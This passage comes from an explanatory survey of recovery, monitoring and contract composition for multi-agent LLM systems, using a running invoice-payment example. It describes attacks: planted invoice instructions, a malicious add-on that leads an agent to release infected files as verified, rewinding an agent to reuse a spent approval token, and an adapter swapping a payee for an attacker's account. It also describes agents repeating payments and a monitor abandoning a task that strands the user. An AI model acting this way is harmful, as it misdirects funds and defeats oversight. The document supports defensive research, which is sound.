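| After issue | Issued | The agent continues with the existing record |
| After prepare, before the bank pays | Prepared | The bank receives the key for the first time and pays |
| After the bank pays, before commit | Prepared | The bank recognises the key and returns the first result |
| After commit | Committed | The ledger allows no further payment |

In the second and third cases, the ledger doesn't show whether the bank has paid, but sending the same key is safe either way. If Ana revokes the payment before the prepare step, the payment can't begin. Once the ledger has marked it as prepared, it is too late to cancel and she needs compensation instead.

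Xu and colleagues argue that a payment approved b times will happen at most b times. Their argument assumes that the standard form is correct, nobody rolls back the ledger, the principals are authenticated and the bank honours the key. If the bank ignores the key, the ledger still limits how many payments agents may start, but not how many the bank makes, so a company would have to check the account's recent transactions before retrying.

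In the same study, across 10,152 runs with three families of models, agents repeated an equivalent request after an uncertain outcome in 39.8% of cases, and in 58.0% when the acknowledgement was lost. Single-use tokens stopped an agent from reusing the old token, but the issuer gave it a new one every time it asked. CapLease prevented all of these duplicates, and no duplicate payment occurred in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted its processes, provided the receiving service honoured keys. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the durable record rather than the form of the token. In *AID-Guard* (2026), an exact retry similarly returns the original authorisation and creates no second capability.

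Converting equivalent calls to the same standard form is the hardest part to get right. In a test of 324 pairs of equivalent calls, the software failed to match 13.9% of them before the researchers added rules for each tool, and 0.9% afterward. The system also relies on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers mislabeled tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

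### What a restore can bring back

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which no attacker was involved. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact counts are uncertain.

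Restoring a checkpoint correctly can also create a combination of facts that was never true. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, identify five ways this can happen, which could affect Ana as follows:

- The checkpoint omits part of the system. The orchestrator returns to its earlier state, but a helper it created later keeps running.
- The checkpoint combines records from different moments. It says that the register check passed but contains an account number from before the check.
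- The outside world has changed. The supplier was in the register at the time of the checkpoint but has since been removed.
- The agent makes a different choice the second time, and an approval for its first plan is applied to the new one.
- The checkpoint predates an effect, as with the payment sent twice.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the first problem on Hermes, a general-purpose agent. A malicious add-on told the agent to remove some malware, scan the cleaned files, and then perform a step that was bound to fail. The user restored the files to a checkpoint from before the cleaning, but the agent's record of the successful scan remained. The agent then released the infected files as verified. The scan result and the checkpoint were both genuine, so checking them for tampering would have found nothing.

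Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore authority it has already used. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an employee obtains a manager's single-use approval token to delete one customer's data, and the agent uses it. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, when the token still appears unused, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. When the service checked only the token's signature, both attempts to reuse the token succeeded. When it kept a list of spent tokens, it rejected every attempt. Binding the approval to the first customer would have prevented the switch to another customer, but this kind of binding wouldn't stop someone from using Ana's approval to pay the same invoice twice.

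A list of spent tokens prevents reuse only if restoring a backup doesn't also roll back the list. If Ana's company restored its ledger from last night's backup, a payment made this morning would look unpaid, and a grant she revoked this morning would look valid. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported case in HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing secrets, where a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a database snapshot. Ana's contract could require the monitor to cancel every existing grant whenever someone restores the ledger. Ana would then have to reapprove any unfinished payments after someone checked them against the bank's records.

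### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as a reference number or timestamp, and looks at those that express intent, such as the payee and the amount. There are three possible outcomes:

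- If the calls mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the recorded result without carrying out the action again. This is a replay.
- If they differ, it blocks the new call, shows the earlier one, and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch of the task. This is a fork.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

The rule lets someone rewind a task to try a different approach, which a simple ban on repeated calls would prevent. Its weakness is the language model that makes the comparison. If the model mistook July's invoice for the June one already paid, the agent would report a payment that never happened. If the model judged a duplicate to be different, the protection would depend on who could authorise the fork, so Ana's contract should require her approval for any fork that involves a payment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge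 that the model could be wrong or fooled, and they haven't yet implemented ACRFence.

Current frameworks don't reliably support even the basic version of this rule. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) specifies six properties that an agent framework should satisfy when it resumes work. For example, each effect should happen at most once, each approval should count only once, and a fork should follow the answer given for that fork. Khan tested five frameworks with fixed programs that used no language model, and no two frameworks behaved alike. LangGraph 1.2.9 recorded a second answer to a paused request but continued to use the first. If Ana approved a payment, rewound the task and then refused, software with this fault could still make the payment.

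Khan also found that an approval that was used only once when processes resumed one after another could be used many times when they resumed simultaneously. In most of his tests, every process that resumed simultaneously carried out the approved action. He fixed this by making each process claim the approval in shared storage before doing any work, much like CapLease's prepare step. Khan is an independent researcher and hasn't yet released his test software, so others can't easily check the results.

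### Sagas and compensation

A ledger can prevent a second payment, but recovering the first requires compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed organising this as a saga, which divides a long transaction into smaller ones that each take effect immediately and have their own compensating action. If one of these transactions fails, the system runs the compensating actions for those already completed.

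Suppose Ana's system pays a supplier, marks the invoice as paid and notifies the warehouse to expect a delivery, but then detects that the order was a duplicate. It could reverse these steps in reverse order by cancelling the delivery, marking the invoice as unpaid and requesting a refund. This wouldn't restore the original state, because the refund is a second transaction that both parties can see, and the warehouse may already have made room for the goods.

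Sagas are harder to write for agents because agents choose their steps during the task, so a programmer can't list every possible sequence in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore works from a log of what the agent did. Three of the paper's four authors work for the software company WSO2.

RAC records every tool call as pending before it runs and adds the result afterwards. If a call fails, RAC first retries it when the error looks temporary. It then asks a language model to find another tool for the job. If that fails too, RAC starts a rollback:

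1. It reads the log and works out which actions depended on which.
2. It sorts them so that it compensates for dependent actions before the ones they relied on.
3. For each action, it finds a compensator, the tool that reverses it. The developer can specify this in advance, or the tool's description can name it. Otherwise, RAC asks a language model.
4. It takes the details the compensator needs from the original call, such as the confirmation number of a booking it has to cancel.
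5. It runs the compensator, marks the action as compensated and moves on to the next.

If a compensator fails, RAC logs the error and reports it to the user. The published algorithm also ends the rollback at that point, so if the system couldn't cancel the warehouse delivery, it would never request Ana's refund. A contract for payments should specify which of the remaining compensators run after a failure and who handles the rest.

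RAC also assumes that a tool without a compensator has no side effects. This avoids an error every time an agent prints a line of text, but it would be wrong for an irreversible bank transfer. A contract could require developers to classify every tool as harmless, reversible or irreversible, and RAC could then alert Ana instead of skipping the transfer. Retrying is also risky, because if the bank's reply was lost, switching to a different payment tool could pay the supplier twice. Payments therefore need a durable ledger before RAC's first step. Compensators are effects too, so they must pass the monitor. Otherwise, text planted in the log could lead the language model to send a refund to the wrong account.

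### How well compensation worked

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, which writes a complete plan with compensating actions in advance, and with ordinary LangGraph agents. On a customer-service benchmark, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, and the LangGraph agents in 45% to 90%. A run also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left no side effects.

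The differences were larger on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The researchers ran each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Unexpected failure | RAC | SagaLLM | LangGraph told to recover from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine stops temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine stops permanently | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

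The flight task is the clearest test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC failed all three attempts with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. The researchers suggest that the model hallucinated, but three runs are too few to establish a cause.

The RAC paper describes RAC as 1.5 to 8 times better than its rivals in speed and token use on complex problems. The flight task only partly supports that claim, since RAC took less than half as long as SagaLLM but used twice as many tokens. The comparison also depends on the researchers' own modified version of SagaLLM, because they couldn't get the published code to run and its authors didn't reply. The results suggest that a log of actual events is a good basis for compensation, but they don't show that RAC would reliably undo a payment.

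### Contaminated memory and surviving agents

Recalling Ana's money wouldn't remove the thief's account number from the system. The reader agent might have saved it to shared memory, the orchestrator might have included it in a summary of supplier changes, and another agent might have turned that summary into instructions for next month's payments. Deleting the original note would leave the copies in the summary and the instructions.

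*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a common weakness in memory systems. Many reduce the influence of old records or delete the visible entries, but don't trace which other records came from them. Of the 435 works it covers, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and only 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

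Even that number combines three different abilities: reverting stored information, compensating for a partly completed task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues think it probably overstates how many works address the last. The survey covers a selected set of publications, so it shows where researchers have concentrated, but not how many products can recover.

To repair Ana's memory, the system needs a record of where each entry came from. If every summary listed its sources, the runtime could find everything derived from the invoice, quarantine it, and rebuild the summaries from clean records. Restoring a backup from last week would be simpler, but it would erase a week of legitimate work and wouldn't help if the contamination was older than the backup. Without a record of sources, the company may have to either discard good information or leave contaminated entries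 in place.

Agents created before anyone discovered the breach present a similar problem. In the model used by Wu and colleagues, a subagent outside the checkpoint can keep its later state when the main agent returns to an earlier state. Ana's restored orchestrator might have no record of telling a helper to pay the thief again at three o'clock, so it would omit that helper if asked for a list. The list has to come from the monitor's record of who created each agent and on whose behalf.

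The monitor can refuse calls from that helper and its descendants by cancelling the grant they share. The runtime should also stop them and quarantine anything they wrote to memory, because even without the grant they can mislead agents that have authority. The system should then create replacements with new grants rather than copy the old agents' state, which could bring the contamination back.

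The company still has to show that the protected property holds again. For Ana, that means confirming that the register matches a trusted copy, no surviving grant permits the bad payment, and no active memory derives from the hostile invoice. Someone should also match every payment on the bank statement to exactly one committed entry in the ledger. If the restored system relies on an old approval or security check, the monitor should verify that the approval or check still applies to the current account number. Until all this is done, the monitor should keep refusing payments, even if the agents appear to be working normally.

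### When stopping safely leaves the user worse off

Refusing to continue can also harm the person the contract is supposed to protect. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a person whose agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment. The letting agency's agent then demands the person's complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly refuses to send them and ends the task. The person loses the apartment and the deposit, and receives only an error message.

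A human applicant could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should give its user the same choice. Before it abandons a task with an irreversible loss at stake, it should show the user a short summary of what is complete, what it has undone, what is pending and what can't be reversed. An audit log written for investigators wouldn't serve this purpose. Because the user might be asleep when the choice arises, the contract should also specify a default action and, if possible, someone else who can decide.

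Bhatia and Neuman propose putting the compensating action for reversible losses inside the capability token. SagaLLM keeps its compensating actions in the plan, but an agent at another company receives only the token and may never see the plan, so the remedy has to be in the token. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a token that authorizes an agent to cause someone a loss should also carry the authority and instructions to remedy it, and they reject the objection that compensation belongs in workflow software.

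Ana's token could allow one payment of up to $500 before midnight and one request to recall that payment during the following week. The permission to recall would need to remain valid after the payment is cancelled, and agents passing on the token shouldn't be able to remove it. Ordinary attenuation would let them remove it, because it permits any narrowing of the token's permissions. The recall permission should also specify the account that receives the returned money, or a hijacked agent could use the recall to steal it.

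The proposal leaves some practical problems unsolved. A service may be able to verify a token offline, but it can't learn offline that another company has abandoned the task and that it must now compensate. Bhatia and Neuman haven't built or tested such a token, and they note that the companies might dispute who is legally responsible for the remedy. No token could recover the deposit if the agency is entitled to keep it.

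Bhatia and Neuman also warn that reliable recovery could weaken the checks that come before an action. If payments were easy to recall, a developer might stop asking Ana to confirm unusual ones and let the system fix its mistakes afterwards. The developer would get a smoother product, while Ana would bear the risk of a failed recall. Economists call this moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman present it as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in multi-agent systems, and note that researchers still debate a similar effect in road safety.

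They suggest permanently lowering an agent's reputation score whenever its action triggers compensation. That would keep a successful recovery from hiding the original mistake, but it could discourage a company from starting a recovery that would count against its own agent. Ana's contract could reduce that risk by letting the monitor start the recovery and write the record. It could also require her confirmation for unusual payments, no matter how often past recalls had succeeded.

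## Combining the contracts of several components

Ana's contract covers her payment system as a whole, but companies usually assemble such systems from parts. One vendor may supply the register check and another the payment tool, each with its own contract. Even if every part meets its contract, the system can still pay the thief.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for checking whether components work together. Each component's contract lists assumptions about what the component receives and guarantees about what it produces. The guarantees apply only while the assumptions hold. To combine components, an engineer tries to discharge each assumption by finding a connected component's guarantee that makes it true. Any remaining assumption becomes an assumption of the whole system.

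Suppose a register check passes its output to a payment tool:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Register check | The register is correct | The supplier's name is in the register |
| Payment tool | The account belongs to a registered supplier | The money goes to the account in the request |

Two components can both keep their contracts and still let an attack through. Suppose an invoice has a real supplier's name and a thief's account number. A check passes the invoice because the name is in the supplier register. The payment tool assumes the account is registered too, and sends the money to the thief. The check's contract guarantees nothing about the account, and the payment tool's contract guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. An engineer could have found this gap beforehand by comparing the two contracts, because a registered name doesn't imply a registered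 account. Extending the check to the account number would close the gap.

The justification for the components' assumptions also mustn't be circular. Suppose the orchestrator's contract guarantees that it sends only checked accounts if it receives only checked accounts from the payment agent, and the payment agent's contract guarantees the same about what it sends to the orchestrator. Every assumption then matches a guarantee, but neither component has to check an account. At least one guarantee needs a basis outside the circle, such as a lookup in the register.

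### Flow rules split among components

Rules about information flow can fail in the same way. In *Information-flow Interfaces and Security Lattices*, Bartocci, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) write such rules as no-flow relations, each of which forbids information from passing from one port of a system to another. A relation that ends at one of a component's inputs is an assumption, because only the component's neighbours can ensure that it holds. Otherwise it is a guarantee.

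In one example, several devices in a car share a communication bus. The bus carries data from a wheel sensor to the odometer, and from distance warners to the brakes. The brakes are safety-critical, so data from the less reliable wheel sensor must not reach them. Forbidding the bus to pass wheel data to the brakes isn't enough, because the data could travel over the bus to the odometer, from there to the distance warners by another connection, and then over the bus to the brakes as part of a distance reading. The bus's contract also needs to assume that nothing from the wheel sensor or the odometer enters the distance warners' signals, and the components connected to the bus need to guarantee this.

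Ana's shared memory could also leak her bank statement indirectly. The memory's contract might forbid it to give the statement to the reader agent, which corresponds with suppliers. But the payment agent could read the statement, summarize it in a new note about the supplier, and leave that note for the reader agent. The memory's contract has to assume that the payment agent's notes contain nothing from the statement, and the payment agent's contract has to guarantee it.

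Once the interfaces fit together, separate teams can build the components, and the assembled system will satisfy the original rule if each component meets its interface. That would suit agents from different vendors. But the formalism describes only forbidden flows, so it can't express that Ana has authorised one payment before midnight. The paper is also theoretical and doesn't test the formalism on agents.

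### Continuity's chain of evidence

Zheng and Yang apply assume-guarantee reasoning to agents' actions. In their system, Continuity, a component's contract lists the component's assumptions and guarantees, the fields it must preserve, and the fields it may transform. For each field the component may transform, the contract names the relation that must hold between its old and new values.

In the reference design, a request passes through a memory component, a gateway that checks it against policy, and an adapter that converts it to the form the outside service expects. The gateway's contract requires the memory component's guarantee that it preserved the request's context, and the adapter's contract requires the gateway's guarantee that policy permits the action. A verifier makes each guarantee available to later components only after checking the step that produced it, which rules out circular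 arguments.

The chain begins with a signed root grant. For Ana's payment, the grant would name her, the agent and the task, list the permitted tools, limit fields such as the amount, and set an expiry time. A trusted entry point signs the first record of the request, and a separate authority signs the grant. Without the grant, a compromised component could start its own chain and claim any authority. Attenuation wouldn't prevent this, because it only stops authority from growing after the chain begins.

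Untrusted values, such as the amount on Ana's invoice, need a typed release, which is a signed endorsement that lets one value from one source fill one field. The release includes a permitted range and a digest of the exact value. Without the digest, a release for "any amount up to $500" would let a dishonest component change $480 to $499.

### The approved merchant and the attacker's account

Zheng and Yang illustrate the main danger with a payment. The gateway approves a transfer to a merchant's alias, a short name for the merchant's bank account. The adapter has to replace the alias with an account number.

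| Field | What the gateway approved | What the adapter sent |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Transfer | Transfer |
| Source | Account 17 | Account 17 |
| Destination | The alias of merchant 9 | The attacker's account |
| Amount | 5000 | 5000 |

The adapter's signature on the result shows that the adapter produced this request and that nobody has altered it since, but not that merchant 9 owns the account. A list of permitted tools doesn't help either, since the operation is still a transfer. Even a permit for one exact payment wouldn't help if the system issued it after the adapter made the change, because the permit would name the attacker's account.

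The system can't simply forbid the change, because honest payments need it too. Continuity instead requires a transformation witness, a statement that a trusted directory signs with its own key. The witness links the alias to the correct account number, and is valid only for this task and this adapter, until it expires. The verifier then checks that

approved destination = alias in the witness, and
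final destination = account in the witness

The adapter could pay the attacker only with a witness that links merchant 9 to the attacker's account, and it can't sign one without the directory's key. A genuine witness for a different merchant would contain the wrong alias. The directory is therefore part of the trusted computing base, like Ana's supplier register.

After checking the whole chain, the verifier issues a single-use permit. The permit binds the caller, the task, the receiving service, the current policy and a digest of the exact action. Immediately before it acts, the service checks all of these and checks whether anyone has revoked the grant.

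Components must also keep any facts that a later check needs. If the adapter drops the record of an account number's source, the payment service can't distinguish a legitimate request from a fraudulent one, so it must block both or allow both. Zheng and Yang prove this for any field that a later decision depends on.

The paper's main theorem states that every protected effect has a complete and current chain of evidence, even if the model planning the actions is malicious. The proof shows that the chain starts from a valid grant and that each permitted step preserves what the earlier steps established. It assumes sound cryptography and seven conditions, including complete mediation. It covers an abstract model of the system, and nobody has formally shown that the Python prototype follows that model.

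### Tests of Continuity

The researchers designed 32 classes of fault, such as a missing witness, a swapped destination or a reused permit. They tested each class in four domains (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 instances per combination, for 2,560 attacks in total. The tests used no language model. Instead, the test software inserted the harmful action directly, as if the attacker already controlled the planner.

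| Configuration | What it checks | Attacks that caused harm | Fault-domain pairs stopped, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | Nothing | 100.0% | 0 |
| Tool allowlist | The name of the tool | 100.0% | 0 |
| Policy gateway | Authority and policy before the adapter | 96.9% | 4 |
| Gateway with provenance | The same, plus the source of each field | 84.4% | 20 |
| Permit alone | The exact action after the adapter | 81.3% | 24 |
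| Gateway and permit | Policy before the adapter and the exact action after it | 65.6% | 44 |
| Continuity | The whole chain | 0.0% | 128 |

Combining the gateway with the permit left most of the faults open, because neither control checked what happened between them. This is another case of the alias problem, and it supports the argument that combining good controls doesn't necessarily make a system secure.

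The percentages mean little outside this test. Zheng and Yang founded the vendor ZAST.AI, and they chose the faults, built the defence and designed the weaker configurations, which aren't copies of rival products. The 20 instances of each combination change details such as names and amounts but repeat the same fault. The 65.6% is the 84 open combinations divided by 128, so a different list of faults would have produced a different figure. These deterministic conformance tests show that the software enforces the rules its designers had in mind, and Zheng and Yang warn against reading the zero as an estimate of real attack rates.

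Removing individual checks helps show what each one contributes. Without checks on the source of each field, 24 of the 128 combinations caused harm again. Removing the contract checks had the same effect, as did leaving one route unmediated. Without the check on transformation witnesses, eight combinations caused harm again. Removing the rule against growing authority caused no harm to return, because other checks caught the same faults.

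Continuity also completed all 700 legitimate tasks, 300 of which needed a typed release. In another 200 tasks, an outside value had no release, and the system referred each task for further approval. Verifying a chain took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the full sequence from producing the evidence to carrying out the action took a median of 7.17 milliseconds. In the slowest 5% of cases, the full sequence took 8.07 milliseconds or more. These times exclude the model, the network and durable storage, and the payment was simulated in memory.

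### Checking everything at the last step

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, puts the decisive check in one place, a gate immediately before the tool acts. The gate requires three kinds of authority:

- Field authority covers values such as the payee. Each must come from a trusted source or have a typed release for that particular field.
- Effect authority covers content that the tool will interpret, such as a database command or a change to a program. It applies to what the content will do, because the same text can have different effects in different settings.
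- Invocation authority covers whether the call may happen at all. A sentence in an invoice can't trigger a second payment, even if the payee and amount are correct.

All three must refer to the same record of the final action, which the paper calls the action manifest. Otherwise, an agent could combine the authority for one payment with the details of another.

Continuity carries evidence forward so that later components can rely on earlier checks, whereas in Santos-Grueiro's design, text that an agent copies from an untrusted source becomes untrusted again whenever another agent reads it and can act on it. If the reader agent copies a sentence from the invoice into a comment, the payment agent's gate gives that comment no authority. This avoids relying on another component's assessment of the text, but every gate needs its own complete policy.

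The gate should also stop the attacker's account in the alias example, because nothing trusted authorises that value. This depends on a trusted host that correctly records what influenced each field. Continuity's assumption is weaker, since it allows for an adapter whose signing key the attacker holds.

Santos-Grueiro tested versions of the gate with some checks missing on 20 attack cases. A version that tracked the sources of a call's arguments stopped 12. One with field permissions but no record of calls stopped 10, and one with a record of calls but no field check stopped eight. The full gate stopped all 20 and allowed six legitimate cases. Santos-Grueiro also built the simplified versions, so the results show why the checks belong together rather than how other products perform.

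Some of these tests used live models, unlike Continuity's. In one set, open-weight models chose an action with an unauthorised field, which the gate is meant to block, in 196 of 300 adversarial cases. Explaining the field rules in the prompt reduced the number to 67. In a separate test of 400 coding tasks, the gate let through no action that lacked authority.

| Outcome of the 400 coding tasks | Number |
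|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The software couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| The change received no effect authority | 61 |
| The change was authorised but didn't complete the task | 35 |

The absence of unauthorised actions depends on the policies and on the code that decides which effects are acceptable. If that code approved a harmful change, the gate would carry it out and the test would count it as authorised.

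### An algebra for combining policies

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, addresses the simpler question of how to combine the policies that apply to one action. The researchers use a fixed rule for each part of the policies. The combined policy keeps the stricter security profile, the tools and data that both policies permit, the smaller budget, the stricter rule about saving usable output before the budget runs out, and every requirement for approval or evidence.

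Suppose Ana's company hires a bookkeeping firm, and both have policies for the agent that pays invoices:

| Term | Ana's company | Bookkeeping firm | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | Medium | High | High |
| Tools | Read invoices, pay, email | Read invoices, pay, search accounts | Read invoices, pay |
| Data | Invoices, supplier register | Invoices, payroll | Invoices |
| Budget for running the agent | $10 | $4 | $4 |
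| Human approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence to record | Payee | Amount, approver | Payee, amount, approver |

A company can combine policies in any order, or include the same policy twice, without changing the result. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as strict as each original, and that it adds no restriction beyond those needed to satisfy both. The table also shows that the combined policy no longer lets the agent read Ana's supplier register, so the agent may be unable to make the payment.

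The algebra combines permissions but has no assumptions to check, so it can't find the gap between the register check and the payment tool. Both policies permit payments, so the combined policy does too, and it doesn't record how an alias became an account number. A company could use the algebra to work out what an agent may do and still need something like Continuity to protect a request as it moves between components.

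Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with one that used ordinary role permissions and a tool allowlist. Their system intervened in 94.8% of 842 unsafe actions, while the comparison system intervened in 67.1%. Agents completed 86.9% of tasks under their system and 90.7% under the comparison system. Their system also interrupted 4.2% of safe actions, twice the comparison rate. In 121 of its 798 interventions on unsafe actions, it asked for approval instead of refusing, and in another 58 it redirected the agent to save some usable output first.

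The 44 unsafe actions that got through came mainly from incorrect or missing descriptions, such as a document with the wrong label or an incomplete list of what a tool could do. The workload was the researchers' own, so the rates may not apply to other companies.

### When two organisations' contracts conflict

If one organisation permits an action and the other forbids it, the safest default is to forbid it. This default fails when the combined contract permits too little to finish the task, as in the bookkeeping example. It is better for the organisations to discover this when they agree on the contracts than after the agent has paid a deposit.

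Choosing the stricter of two contracts doesn't work when neither is stricter overall. Tripathi and colleagues rank their profiles on a single scale from Low to Very High, but they acknowledge that real organisations may need profiles that can't be ranked this way, such as one designed for safety and another for privacy. To combine those, someone has to define a profile that meets both sets of requirements.

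Contracts are harder to combine when one requires something that another forbids. Suppose Ana's company must keep payment records for seven years, but the supplier's contract requires her company to delete the supplier's bank details after 30 days. If the records include those details, applying every restriction can't satisfy both contracts. The companies might agree to keep a record without the full account number, but that depends on why Ana's company needs the records. No rule for combining policies can replace that decision, so the monitor should refuse to start the task until people have made it.

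Organisations may also use the same label for different things. "Confidential" could mean that only the finance team may read a document at Ana's company, but that every employee may read it at the supplier. The companies need a way to translate labels that never widens the set of people who may read the data, even when the data is sent back. If Ana's "finance only" label became "internal" at the supplier and came back as "all staff", a document could lose its protection by being sent there and back. When the other organisation has no label that is strict enough, the agent shouldn't send the data.

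Agreeing on forbidden flows may be easier than agreeing on labels. Bartocci and colleagues give a procedure that turns a list of permitted flows into a lattice of labels. It groups ports that can all send information to one another, orders the groups, and adds any missing joins. They prove that the resulting lattice permits the same flows between the original ports. Ana's company and the supplier could therefore agree that nothing from her statement may reach the supplier's agent, and each could use its own labels internally. Each would still have to trust the other to enforce the agreement.

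Components can also interpret ordinary data fields differently. If Ana's system records $480 as 48,000 cents and the bank's system reads the number as dollars, one contract could approve a payment of $480 and the other a payment of $48,000. Zheng and Yang note that the sender and the verifier must use identical names and formats for fields. Converting between currencies or units would need its own relation and a trusted validator, but their prototype supports only aliases.

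Two companies may be unwilling to show each other their full policies. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes hospitals that share medical records for research. A rule that requires a patient's consent before anyone processes a certain cancer file reveals that the patient may have cancer, so copying every policy to every participant would breach the patient's privacy.

In this framework, the participants share a small set of agreements, and each can issue further policy statements to whoever needs them. Before acting, an agent must present enough of these agreements and statements to prove that the action is permitted. Anyone who receives the proof can check it without knowing all the other policies. The researchers specified the framework in the proof assistant Rocq and tried an implementation on scenarios from an existing medical data system. The work concerns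 software agents in general, so it doesn't test how language models would use such proofs.

Esterhuyse and colleagues also prove that once participants have established that an action is permitted at a given time, no later statement or change to the agreements can overturn that finding. This protects an agent that acted properly from a rule its partner announces afterwards. It also means that an objection may come too late, so if Ana's company wants the right to veto a payment, it has to include that right in the shared agreement before the agents start work.

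## Writing a contract that matches what people intend

Ana typed something like "Pay this invoice." She didn't write the contract that protects her payment. Her instruction doesn't set a limit, say which record of the supplier's bank account to trust, or say what the agent should do if the supplier really has changed banks. Someone has to fill in these details, and the monitor will enforce any mistakes they make.

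According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a correct translation would require the request and the formal policy to agree on whether to allow an action in every state the system can reach. No procedure can check this with certainty, because requests are ambiguous and any program that compares ordinary language with a formal policy will sometimes be wrong. The open problems listed in the paper include defining words such as "sensitive" precisely and bounding the disagreement that remains.

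### When the same payment is a violation

A list of dangerous actions won't capture what Ana wants. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that an action is secure or insecure only in a context, and they define four properties that must all hold:

- Task alignment means that the agent may pursue the user's goal and that its actions so far still serve it.
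- Action alignment means that this particular action serves the goal.
- Source authorisation means that the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation means that data moves only where the permissions of its sources allow.

Suppose the agent pays $480 from account 17 to the supplier's registered account. The call is identical in each row of this table.

| Who asked, and why | Verdict |
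|---|---|
| Ana asked the agent to pay the invoice | Legitimate |
| Ana asked for a summary of her invoices, and a sentence in one of them asked for payment | Violates source authorisation and action alignment |
| Ben, who is logged in but has no rights over account 17, asked the agent to pay | Violates source authorisation, as a confused deputy |

A monitor that has access only to the call can't distinguish these cases. Siu and colleagues describe the judgements behind the four properties as ideals that real systems can only approximate, since nobody can determine by inspecting a model which sentence caused an action.

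Their formal test has a flaw of its own. In words, it is:

secure = task alignment AND action alignment AND (authenticated source OR action alignment) AND data isolation

The "or" lets an agent follow a recipe from a website when the user has asked it to. But an action must satisfy action alignment to pass the test, and that alone makes the part in brackets true, so the source check never changes the result. In one of their examples, a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use, and the agent obeys while buying the right ingredients. They call this a violation of source authorisation, but the formula would accept it. Catching it requires a more detailed rule that specifies which sources may fill which fields.

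### Where the terms come from

A developer can write the policy before anyone uses the agent. This works well for a program with one job, but it is harder to do for a general assistant. The assistant needs its payment tool when the user asks for a refund, but using that tool while summarising an inbox would be theft, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of Google point out in *Sapien*. A fixed policy has to permit payments in both cases or in neither. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) lets developers write different rules for different user intentions, but they still have to foresee those intentions.

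An organisation's standing rules can supply terms that Ana would never think to mention, such as "pay only accounts in the register". *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives such rules priority over the policy for each task, so the task policy can't permit a call that a company rule forbids. In the published algorithm, however, a call that a company rule explicitly permits also goes ahead without a check against the task policy. A company rule that allows payments to registered suppliers would therefore let a hijacked agent pay any of them, whatever Ana had asked for. The company should forbid payments to anyone outside the register and leave the choice of supplier to Ana's task policy.

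An organisation also can't impose its standing rules on other organisations' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems whose participants agree on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. Ana's company can always restrict its own payment agent, but it can't make the supplier's agent check a register unless the supplier agrees.

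The third source is the user, who could approve every action, though this would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. The fourth is a language model that writes a policy for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents a prototype called Conseca. Its policy model reads the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names, but not the text of emails. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

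They tested it on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They also planted an email that asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permits everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each request | 12.0 | Yes |

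The zero is uninformative because every task required the agent to change something. The small difference between 12.2 and 12.0 suggests that a policy written for each request can block the forwarding with almost no further loss of work. Conseca still allowed the forwarding when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves.

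In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policies, the model's explanation doesn't match the rule it drafted. Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The explanation limits recipients to users on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com". That includes addresses that aren't on the list, some of them at outside domains whose names begin with "work.com". If Alice approved the policy after reading only the explanation, she would permit more than she realised. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the explanations match the rules.

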